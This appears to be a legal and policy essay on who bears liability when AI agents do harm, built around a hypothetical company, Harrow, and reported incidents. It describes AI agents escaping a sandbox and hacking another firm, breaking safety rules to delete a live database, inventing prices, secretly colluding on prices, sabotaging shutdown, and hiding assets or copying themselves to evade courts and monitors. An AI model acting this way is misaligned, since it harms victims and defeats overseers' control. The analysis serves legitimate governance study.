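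In some cases, a court might find that a company had guilty knowledge by combining what several employees knew. Suppose one engineer at Harrow saw the agent invent prices during testing, and a buyer there, who hadn't heard about the tests, let it negotiate with the supplier. Together they knew enough to expect a fraud. Petrin reports that some American courts accept this approach, called "collective scienter". The approach is hard to reconcile with a rule that looks for the intent of specific employees, so it may help the supplier in a civil suit more than it helps a prosecutor. It also doesn't help if the testing went well, because the employees' combined knowledge would then give no reason to expect fraud.

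The best real example is a hacking incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. According to *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and confined them to a test environment whose only link to the outside was through a third party's software. The models found a flaw in that software on 9 July and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, and carried out about 17,000 actions there with little or no human direction.

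The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system does the hacking. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could rely on § 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers *reckless* damage. A company that turns off safeguards on a model built to find weaknesses, and leaves it a route to the internet, arguably ignores a known risk.

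But the provision, as the alert quotes it, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Although recklessness is enough for the damage, the prosecutor would still need a person who intended the break-in. OpenAI's staff intended the models to attack a test target, not Hugging Face.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The case shows that a person can be guilty of what his program does after he releases it. But Morris built his program to copy itself to other computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its models.

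They advise companies that plan to reduce any safeguard to first record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the decision, because a documented analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But if the document lists the link to the outside as a weakness and nobody fixed it, the prosecutor has written proof that the company knew about it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the hacking laws are poorly suited to this situation. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Ohm accepts that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but points out that the CFAA requires a person to have acted intentionally. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston went further, telling Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does what would count as a crime if a person did it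 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Petrin thinks such gaps are narrow. He finds one where everyone took reasonable care but unforeseeable harm followed, and another where an offence requires knowledge or intent that nobody had. Even then, he would not call it a true gap if the victim could sue for negligence instead. By that test, Hugging Face may not face a gap, because it could argue that OpenAI was careless in containing its models.

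Weil and Petrin are partly discussing different things. A negligence suit may compensate the victim, but it does not convict anyone. If Harrow's supplier recovers its $400,000, Harrow has paid back money it should never have had. If a human buyer had lied to get that money, the buyer might have gone to prison and Harrow might have had a criminal record.

On 29 September 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The journalist Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious. The case is pending, and a ruling could give the first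 indication of how a judge applies a hacking law to a company whose software acted unprompted.

The Fictive Approach would supply the missing intention. A court would ask whether a human buyer who invented the price history would have committed fraud and, if so, would treat Harrow as it would treat that buyer's employer. This makes sense for the price history, because the agent's log reads much like a dishonest buyer's notes. It makes less sense when an agent repeats a false figure from a website, because the court would have to imagine whether a human who did the same was lying or mistaken.

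### When the supplier is to blame

The firm that sold Harrow its agent may be more at fault than Harrow. An incident in April 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate their responsibility. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a token for PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to erase the volume holding the live database, which took about nine seconds. The backups were stored close enough to the database that they were lost too.

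PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent broke them and later listed the principles it had violated. The token could delete live data, and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation. At least four businesses contributed to the loss: the maker of the model, the maker of the coding tool, the cloud provider and PocketOS. Brinsa distinguishes between the firms that design an agent's instructions and limits, the company that gives it access, and the employee who makes the request. If a customer of PocketOS sued, each business could plausibly blame the others.

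Contracts between these firms will often determine who finally pays, and Petrin notes that disclaimers and waivers complicate this. Harrow's licence might say that the supplier accepts no responsibility for the agent's advice. That term would bind Harrow, but the residents of the flats never signed the licence, so they could still sue the supplier.

A supplier may be liable because its customers let its product make their decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California indicated in 2024 that a vendor like Workday may be liable to applicants for discrimination when employers delegate hiring decisions to its tool. Petrin observes that the court did not object to the delegation, only to the process and its allegedly discriminatory results. He cautions that the ruling rests on anti-discrimination statutes and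 may not apply elsewhere. It should still worry suppliers of shop-running agents, because Luna recruited staff, and a rejected applicant could try the same argument against the supplier of such an agent.

The other main route is product liability, which lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective product, often without proving carelessness. The residents might still struggle with such a claim. Petrin points out that even under strict product liability, whether a product was defective depends partly on what was foreseeable. An agent that gives one bad answer in a million is not obviously defective, and its maker could say that Harrow should have connected it to the manuals.

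The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Product liability law is suited to claims against the firm that made the agent. A European claimant suing a company that only uses an agent would first look for something the company failed to do, such as provide the human oversight that the AI Act requires for sensitive uses.

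In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when creators are "liable for what they build and generate". Several members of Congress doubt that existing law makes creators liable. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) covers one of their bills, and *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley) announces another.

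| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents, in civil and criminal law | An agent hacks; developers are liable if they failed to set reasonable limits on its hacking skills |
| Trahan draft bill | Developers | Their AI causes harm, even if they took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | AI companies | An AI system, which the bill would class as a product, causes harm that supports a product liability claim |

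The Hawley–Murphy bill targets the gap Ohm described, but it would replace the intent requirement with something like negligence for developers. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that defrauds a supplier. Representative Lori Trahan's draft is the broadest of the three and the most open to Petrin's objection, because it would treat every use of AI alike. It would also make a developer pay for harm that a careless customer could have prevented, unless the final text lets the developer recover some of that money from the customer.

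### The FTC chairman's position

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to "anthropomorphizing" AI tools, or treating them as if they were people, and promised to go on objecting throughout his time as chairman. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody responds, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" In his view, calling AI agents independent actors is an attempt to shield companies from responsibility for outcomes they caused.

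He wants to see whether product liability and consumer protection law are enough before new laws are made. The FTC is now testing consumer protection law. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI poses to consumers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the inquiry also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and looks at incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments.

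As Brinsa notes, Ferguson was stating how he intends to enforce the law, with no statute or judgment behind his words. His record also suggests limits to that enforcement. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a provider is not liable for offering a product that customers could use to deceive unless it knows or has reason to know that they will. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. The day he dissented in the Rytr case, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do.

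Under these positions, Harrow would probably be more exposed than its supplier. Harrow uses the tool, so it answers for what the tool tells its customers. The supplier sold a general-purpose agent with many lawful uses. Unless it misdescribed the agent or had reason to expect the misconduct, it has the defence Ferguson would have allowed Rytr. OpenAI could not draw that distinction between supplier and user in the Hugging Face incident, because it had both built the models and used them.

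Ferguson also said that when companies have claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. This is partly true, since OpenAI had asked its models to hack and they did. But the PocketOS agent broke its written rules, and nobody told Opus 5.5 to invent price histories. Brinsa gives a better reason for holding the company responsible, which is that someone always gave the agent its power to act. PocketOS's agent had instructions forbidding what it did, but it also had a working token in a nearby file. Harrow gave its agent a goal, an email account and the authority to negotiate, and could have withheld any of them.

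The audit trails matter whichever reason one prefers. Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need tamper-proof logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Without these logs, a company would find it hard to show that it had set sensible limits, but if it had not, the logs might give the FTC a complete record of that failure.

If the agent is called a tool, Harrow can't blame the software for a bad contract or a misleading statement to a customer. But that label doesn't help a fraud prosecutor, because a tool has no intentions to attribute to its owner. To convict Harrow for the invented price history, the prosecutor must either find a guilty person, as with any other tool, or accept that the agent's own reasoning counts toward intent. Ferguson can avoid this choice because he enforces a different kind of law. The unfairness test in his Rytr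 dissent concerns whether a practice caused substantial injury that consumers could not avoid.

### From the individual to the company

Petrin argues that because a company is already a separate person in law, it should owe its own duty to use AI safely, whether or not any employee was guilty or careless. The residents of the flats would then have to show that Harrow as a whole fell below an objective standard. They would not need to find out whether the engineer, the buyer or the head of operations made the mistake.

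This would help claimants in Britain and Canada, where Petrin thinks the law requires a search for an individual wrongdoer. It would help the residents less if Harrow had tested its agent on 2,000 questions and sampled its answers every day, because a company that meets the standard does not pay. It would not let a court convict Harrow of fraud unless legislators also wrote offences that require no intent or devised a test for a company's intent that does not depend on its staff.

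Petrin rejects the alternative of making the AI agent itself a legal person. A legislature could do this, but it would have to decide the agent's duties, the standard of care and how to punish the agent. The humans and companies behind the agent might use it to shield themselves from liability. Petrin also doubts that claimants would gain much, since courts can already reach assets that an AI system controls.

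A company's liability to outsiders also affects its board. Petrin argues that courts have said little about directors' duties over AI but a good deal about companies' liability for it, so the law on liability can guide the law on directors' duties. A verdict against a company also gives its directors a very specific warning. After a US jury found that Meta and YouTube had deliberately designed addictive platforms that harmed a user, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the boards of Meta and Alphabet would do about that finding.

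Petrin expects directors' personal fault to matter much less in the long run. He thinks that as AI systems make more decisions, and make them better than people do, managers will become stewards who answer for the company's systems, processes and controls rather than for individual choices. He raises the possibility that their personal liability will become irrelevant.

Courts have not yet gone that far. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), which Petrin believes may be the first decision to comment directly on directors' use of AI, the Federal Court of Australia accepted that AI could help boards deal with excessive paperwork. But it warned against reading a summary instead of the documents, and said that "ethical reasoning and judgment rests with directors, not machines". The court was considering directors who use AI to help them read board papers. Harrow's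 directors, whose agent orders the stock before they meet, would find it much harder to say where they had used their own judgment.

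## Whether the threat of liability can restrain a misaligned agent

If regulators fine Harrow $30 million because its AI agent fixed prices with a rival's agent, the loss falls on Harrow's shareholders, not on the agent. The fine can affect the agent's later behavior only if somebody at Harrow or its supplier changes the agent in response. How far liability restrains a misaligned agent therefore depends on how often people make such changes, and on whether owners who fear a fine take precautions in time.

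### From the harm to a changed agent

Liability affects an agent only indirectly, through a sequence of events: the agent does harm, somebody detects it, a court or regulator holds the company responsible, the company or its owner pays, and whoever paid changes how people build, supervise or deploy the agent. An owner who foresees the payment may make the change before any harm occurs, which is the main purpose of the threat.

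Liability improves an agent only if every one of these steps succeeds, which is less likely than any single step succeeding. Suppose victims detect 40% of violations, courts give judgment in 60% of those cases, companies pay 80% of the judgments, and half the companies that pay find and fix the right fault. With these invented and probably generous figures, fewer than 10% of violations would lead to a better agent.

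A misaligned agent can protect itself most effectively at the detection stage. A customer who pays $40 for a drill does not know that it would have cost $34 if the agents had not agreed to fix the price, so the agents' messages may be the only evidence of the agreement.

Courts can be slow to rule even when the harm is public. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued on 16 November over that incident and other alleged attacks, claiming that OpenAI had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A ruling could take years, and OpenAI will presumably have replaced the models by then.

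The last step can fail even if the company pays in full and wants to improve. Arbel and colleagues compare training a model to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn to avoid the living room but still urinate in the bedroom. Similarly, if Harrow's supplier penalises the agent for emailing a rival, the agent may learn to follow the rival's published prices instead. American and British competition law generally forbIds agreements between competitors but lets each one independently match a public price, so customers could go on paying $40 without anyone breaking the law.

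Punishing a human may change just as little. *machine organizations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that jailing an officer who holds a title but does not do the job leaves the organisation working as before. It also points out that employees hold much of the power in today's technology companies because they can stop working. A company that replaces its staff with agents loses that check, which can take effect long before a court hears of the problem.

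### Owners with too little to lose

A company with too few assets cannot pay for the harm it causes, and its owner therefore has less reason to prevent that harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. If harm *H* occurs with probability *p*, and the owner has assets *A* at risk, the owner expects to pay:

*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts, since nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing $12 million of harm in a year, and its company has $2 million. The expected harm is 5% of $12 million, or $600,000, but the owner's expected liability is only 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. A $300,000 safeguard that removed the risk would prevent twice its cost in expected harm, but the owner would not buy it because it would save him only $100,000. He would need to have at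 least $6 million at risk for the safeguard to save him as much as it cost.

The owner's shortage of assets distorts other decisions too. A measure that cut the harm from $12 million to $3 million, without making it less likely, would be worth $450,000 a year to the victims. The owner would gain nothing from it, because he loses $2 million in either case. He may also keep running a business that should close. If it earns $250,000 a year before liability, he expects to keep $150,000 while outsiders bear an expected $500,000 of uncompensated harm.

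These sums are correct only if victims always find out who harmed them. If they find out one time in three, even a rich company's expected liability falls to $200,000, and it too would skip the safeguard. Courts could restore the rich company's incentive by tripling the damages, but this would have no effect on a company that could not have paid the original sum.

Capital rules raise *A*. In this example, a minimum of more than $6 million would persuade the owner to buy the safeguard, but $1 million would not. Whoever sets the minimum, as Delaware's Secretary of State would for AICs, must therefore estimate roughly how much harm an agent could do, which is hard if the agent can take up new activities. The money must also stay in the company until the victims claim it.

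Insurance can work without each company holding a large fund. An insurer covering the full $12 million would charge at least $600,000 without the safeguard and much less with it, so the owner would save money by spending $300,000 on the safeguard. But the law would have to require this policy, because he would not voluntarily pay $600,000 to protect himself from an expected loss of $100,000. The insurer must also be able to tell whether the safeguard works. It can easily check a spending cap, but it would struggle to check a supplier's assurance that an agent is honest. If it charges the same premium with or without the safeguard, the owner has no reason to buy the safeguard.

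Making owners liable for whatever the company cannot pay also raises *A*. An owner with $50 million would face the full expected cost of $600,000 and buy the safeguard. But he could put a company with few assets between himself and the business, so the law would have to reach past that company too. The problem would be worst if the agent itself were legally liable, since *A* would be zero for an agent with no assets. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) considers a self-driving car with its own legal personality. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

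*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) shows how the law could instead hold a parent business liable. In its example, an agent called Orphan AI breaks away from its "Parent" and forms a company under a future law. Strict liability could make Parent answer for Orphan's acts even if responsible programming would not have prevented the break. Arbel and colleagues doubt that liability deters anyone in such a case, since Parent had no precaution to take. They are right about precautions, but Parent also chose to build and release the agent, and having to pay for unavoidable accidents gives a business a reason to consider whether an agent is worth having.

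### Which agent to hold responsible

Arbel and colleagues want the law to put pressure on agents directly as well as on their owners, which requires it to tell one agent from another. They illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out cheap open-source models to test nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

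Investigators in this story have to establish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties an agent's act to the human or company behind it, so that a court can ask whether that human or company was at fault. "Thick" identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that made the decision.

Thin identity is easy to establish at Harrow because the company bought its agent and gave it an email account. Thick identity is much harder because the supplier's model may also run in hundreds of other businesses, each with its own instructions and memory. If Harrow deletes its copy and installs a fresh one with the same instructions, it is unclear what has been punished, and the new copy may behave the same way. Changes to the model, instructions or memory also make it uncertain how long the same agent has been in charge. An outsider cannot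 settle these questions by inspecting the model's numerical weights.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the consequences with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna takes the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty continues to misbehave. To deter the twins, a court must treat them as two people in the first case and as one in the second, so it has to know what they want.

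The second case could easily arise in price-fixing. Harrow's agent and its rival's agent may be copies of one model that share an aim, such as high margins across the hardware trade. The threat of deleting Harrow's copy would not deter them if the rival's copy would go on achieving that aim.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents would run and humans would own. An A-corp would hold property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name, and a public record would identify its owners. The owners would give a managing agent a secret digital key, and the law would treat every act signed with the key as the A-corp's own. The managing agent could give other agents narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100, and withdraw them later. An A-corp could not argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority, because the law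 would not recognise any actor below the A-corp.

The signatures solve the problem of thin identity because each one can be traced to an A-corp and then to its owner. The A-corp is meant to produce thick identity through self-interest. It would own the resources its agents need for their goals, above all computing power. A manager that shared its key with an agent with different goals could lose everything the A-corp had, so it would share control only with agents it trusted and closely monitor the rest. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals. A fine would deter these A-corps because it would take away resources their managers need, and outsiders would not have to know how many agents each A-corp contained.

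The evidence that agents respond to penalties includes an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the legal consequences change. This evidence is useful but limited, because a model that reacts to a penalty described in the simulation may not give the same weight to a remote risk of prosecution while it runs a business for months.

The judgment-proof problem also applies to an A-corp, which cannot pay a penalty larger than its assets. Suppose an A-corp with $2 million could gain $3 million by fixing prices, with a one in three chance of detection and a $12 million penalty. The expected penalty would be $4 million if the A-corp could pay in full, but it can lose only its $2 million, so the expected loss is about $670,000 and a rational manager fixes the prices. Fines also have little effect on an agent that has nearly finished its task. An agent whose goal is a sales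 target for 31 December has no use for computing power in January, so a fine that reduces what it can buy then would do little to deter it.

Even a manager with a lot to lose can protect its resources by hiding its violations instead of obeying the law, and its choice depends on how likely detection is. The selection process does not solve this, because A-corps that conceal their offences well survive just as surely as those that commit none. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's appetite for resources is usually seen as a danger, but argue that it can also give the law leverage. Both may be true, since the same appetite gives an agent a reason to hide its assets from the courts.

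### Companies that copy themselves

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose companies that machines run alone in *The Rights Monster*. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They argue that almost any legal rights for AI would gradually lead to humans losing power. In a companion essay, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) points out that an agent running a company in effect acquires the rights companies have gained over centuries, including the right to spend money on American elections.

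*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario that bears directly on deterrence. In it, thousands of "machine corporations" register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them.

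Splitting a business lowers *A* in Shavell's formula without making the group any poorer. If one company holds $2 million, a court can take all of it. If a thousand companies hold $2,000 each, a judgment against one takes $2,000, and the agents can still buy 99.9% as much computing power as before. For a 5% risk, expected liability falls from $100,000 to $100.

Arbel and colleagues think copying is less attractive to an agent than it looks. A copy of a model's weights, which they compare to DNA in a test tube, does nothing without resources to run it, and the original agent can no longer use any resources it gives the copy. Each new A-corp would also have to register and raise capital, and dividing a business into a million pieces makes it harder to manage.

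These are good reasons for an agent not to split a business for its own sake. They are weaker when a large fine is coming, because a group loses very little of its money by moving it between companies under common control. Creditors can ask a court to reverse transfers made to avoid paying them, but they would have to trace each one, and agents can make transfers faster than courts can examine them.

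Some human directors do the same thing with "phoenix" companies. One company collapses owing money, and its directors start again under a new name with the same staff and customers. British law responds partly by disqualifying the directors, who cannot copy themselves, but a group of companies without human managers has nobody to disqualify.

Although their conclusions differ, both camps would tie every company to identifiable people. An A-corp would always have identifiable human owners, so a regulator could see that one person owned all thousand companies. Hoel and Aguirre would go further and require every company that does business in a country to name a person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. Markovic reports that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person. A company could, for example, name someone like Hale, the director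 who approved whatever an AI agent sent him.

Hoel and Aguirre also have not settled how far one country may restrict companies formed in another. This will matter more if more jurisdictions adopt permissive rules. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of non-human company in June 2026, according to Markovic. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut machine corporations off from banks. Arbel and colleagues similarly rely on governments' ability to impose conditions on access to American markets and to computing power. Access to computing power may become harder to control. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 research post from Anthropic on the possibility of AI models replicating themselves without access to a data centre.

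### Controls that work before the harm

Liability works slowly and through other people, so owners and governments may do better to control what an agent can do. The main controls depend to different degrees on assumptions about the agent.

Limits on an agent's authority require the fewest assumptions. If Harrow's pricing agent has no way to send messages outside the company, it cannot email a rival, whatever its goals are. The A-corp's narrow permissions work the same way. But such limits work only if someone anticipates the dangerous action and the agent doesn't find another way to carry it out. The coding agent at PocketOS got around its limits by using a token from an unrelated file. Harrow's agent has to publish prices to do its job, and it could use them to signal to a rival.

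*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry would list each agent as a "legal object" tied to an identified legal person. Copies that an agent made of itself would also count as agents.

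AULA would also check agents' conduct as it happened. Each agent would have a machine-readable legal document, and software would test the agent's acts against that document and the law in force at the time. The proposal mentions price-fixing among the unlawful schemes that agents from different organisations might pursue together. If Harrow's agent drafted an email proposing a $40 minimum, the system could block it before it reached the rival's agent. The system would also have what the proposal calls a legal kill switch, which would end an agent's authority to act.

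This assumes that the agent acts where the software can monitor it. A misaligned agent has a strong reason to run an unregistered copy of itself, and the proposal lists participants outside the framework among its limits. To address this, it recommends that organisations deal only with registered agents. That might work well for banks and large wholesalers, but it would do little to stop two agents that both wanted to conspire, since neither would insist on seeing the other's registration. The software would also have to recognise an illegal agreement in messages that two capable agents had written to look innocent.

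Logs can reveal an agent's motives only if its recorded reasons are its real ones and people can read them. Hoel and Aguirre doubt that people will be able to. Markovic reports their warning that a machine corporation's intentions could be somewhere in millions or billions of documents, and that some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Hoel and Aguirre would ban such reasoning and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. The ban seems worthwhile even for an owner who never expects to be in court, because a board has to find a bad motive before it can correct it. But readable reasoning may still be false, and investigators might search the logs with another AI system, which they would also need to check.

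An agent can be stopped only if it does not resist or cannot resist effectively. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Several models that already resisted did so more when they read that the computer held their only copy. Engineers can rely less on the agent's cooperation by placing the shutdown switch outside its reach. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA that confines each agent and can use separate hardware to isolate it if it tries to leave.

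AI agents have no legal rights today, so nobody needs an agent's consent to switch it off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that US law would allow a compulsory off-switch in almost every safety-related case even if courts recognised some AI systems as natural persons. The switch would have to suspend the system reversibly, preserving its weights and state, because permanent deletion would raise harder legal questions. Preserving the agent might also reduce its resistance, since some models resisted more when they learned they were the only copy. But Arbel and colleagues point out that saving the weights would reassure an agent only if it identified with them rather than with its memory or current task.

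All these controls try to contain the agent. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes instead that developers design agents to obey the law, and to refuse illegal acts even when their users order them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Programmers would not have to translate each rule into code, because modern models can read statutes and judgments directly. Such an agent would refuse to fix prices even when no one was watching, which none of the other controls can ensure.

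Obedience to law is also a narrower aim than full alignment. An agent that misunderstood Harrow's goals would do much less damage if it still obeyed the law. But developers would have to instil that obedience with the same imperfect training that produced the misunderstanding, and many models have followed criminal instructions in tests.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which someone gives an AI all the world's financial data and laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". The AI would probably find a stream of loopholes, some beyond human comprehension. Sanctions would fail because the AI would do nothing that a court could recognise as unlawful. The paper calls it an open question whether designers could instead build agents that regard themselves as bound by law. Even if a test could distinguish such agents from those that merely behave lawfully,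 it might not help for long, because AI agents tend to find ways to pass tests without doing what the testers wanted. Harrow's agent, for example, might notice that it could keep drills at $40 by following its rival's published prices. An agent that merely avoided illegality would do so, but one that accepted the purpose of competition law might not.

### One secret agreement in four kinds of company

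Suppose an AI agent managing a company secretly agrees with a rival's agent to keep the price of drills at $40. Customers overpay by $3 million, which the company gains as profit. The chance that anybody finds out is one in three, and fines and damages would then total $12 million. No human at the company knew of the agreement. Real penalties differ between countries, but assuming the same total for each company shows the effect of its legal form.

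| Company | Who pays the $12 million | Who could have stopped the agreement | What would probably change next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation with ample assets | The corporation, and so its shareholders | The board, the head of operations or the supplier | The board restricts or replaces the agent |
| UK company with ample assets | The company, and so its shareholders | The board, senior managers or the supplier | The board restricts or replaces the agent, and directors fear disqualification |
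| LLC with $2 million | The LLC pays $2 million and the victims lose the rest | The owner, if there still is one, or the supplier | Perhaps nothing, since the owner can put the same agent in a new LLC |
| AIC with $2 million | The AIC pays $2 million, and its member may have to supply the rest | The member or the supplier | The state can dissolve the company and refuse a new application |

Harrow itself, the Delaware corporation, expects to pay a third of $12 million, or $4 million, for a $3 million gain. It would therefore spend up to $1 million to prevent the agreement, even if its directors cared only about profit. Liability works reasonably well here, though it gives Harrow a reason to spend only $1 million to prevent $3 million of harm to customers. The directors have less at stake personally, because they would probably owe nothing unless they had consciously ignored a warning. Individuals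 can go to prison for up to ten years for price-fixing under American law, but prosecutors need somebody who knowingly joined the agreement.

Directors in Delaware can sometimes protect themselves by knowing less, but British law puts more pressure on directors who did not know of a violation. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British competition law, can ask a court to disqualify a director if the company broke that law and the director's part in it makes them unfit to manage a company. The court can take into account that a director did not know of the violation but ought to have known. A director who never asked what the agent was emailing to competitors could therefore be disqualified. This is probably the most useful personal sanction among the four companies, because it gives a person a reason to look for what the agent is hiding.

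If the owner withdraws the extra profit as it comes in, the LLC's expected liability is only a third of $2 million, or about $670,000. On average, he is $2.3 million better off if the agent conspires and he does not find out beforehand. He may not have wanted it to fix prices, but he has a strong financial reason not to investigate. If the founder has withdrawn from the LLC and left it without members, nobody inside it has a reason to investigate, and only outsiders such as its supplier, its bank or a court can intervene.

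An AIC could resemble either the corporation or the LLC, depending on whether a court held that Harrow, as the member, had to restore the AIC's capital after a large loss. If it did, Harrow would again face the full $12 million and have the same reason to take precautions. If not, Harrow would risk little more than the LLC's owner. Delaware's draft more clearly improves the other parts of the chain. The agent would have to record its acts, a court would presume that it knew and intended what it did, and the Secretary of State could suspend the test without waiting for a trial. These measures help only after somebody has found the agreement, and the draft does not require anyone to read the records.

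Competition authorities have long relied on conspirators to expose one another. The United States and the United Kingdom offer leniency to the first company that confesses, so each cartel member fears that another will confess first. When two AI agents conspire secretly, no human at either company knows there is anything to confess. A law-abiding agent might report a rival's approach, but two copies of one model that share a goal have no such reason to betray each other. Their owners would learn of the agreement only by checking for it.

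Even a successful case against Harrow would correct only Harrow's agent. The supplier could leave the model unchanged for its other customers unless somebody also sued the supplier or enough customers threatened to leave.
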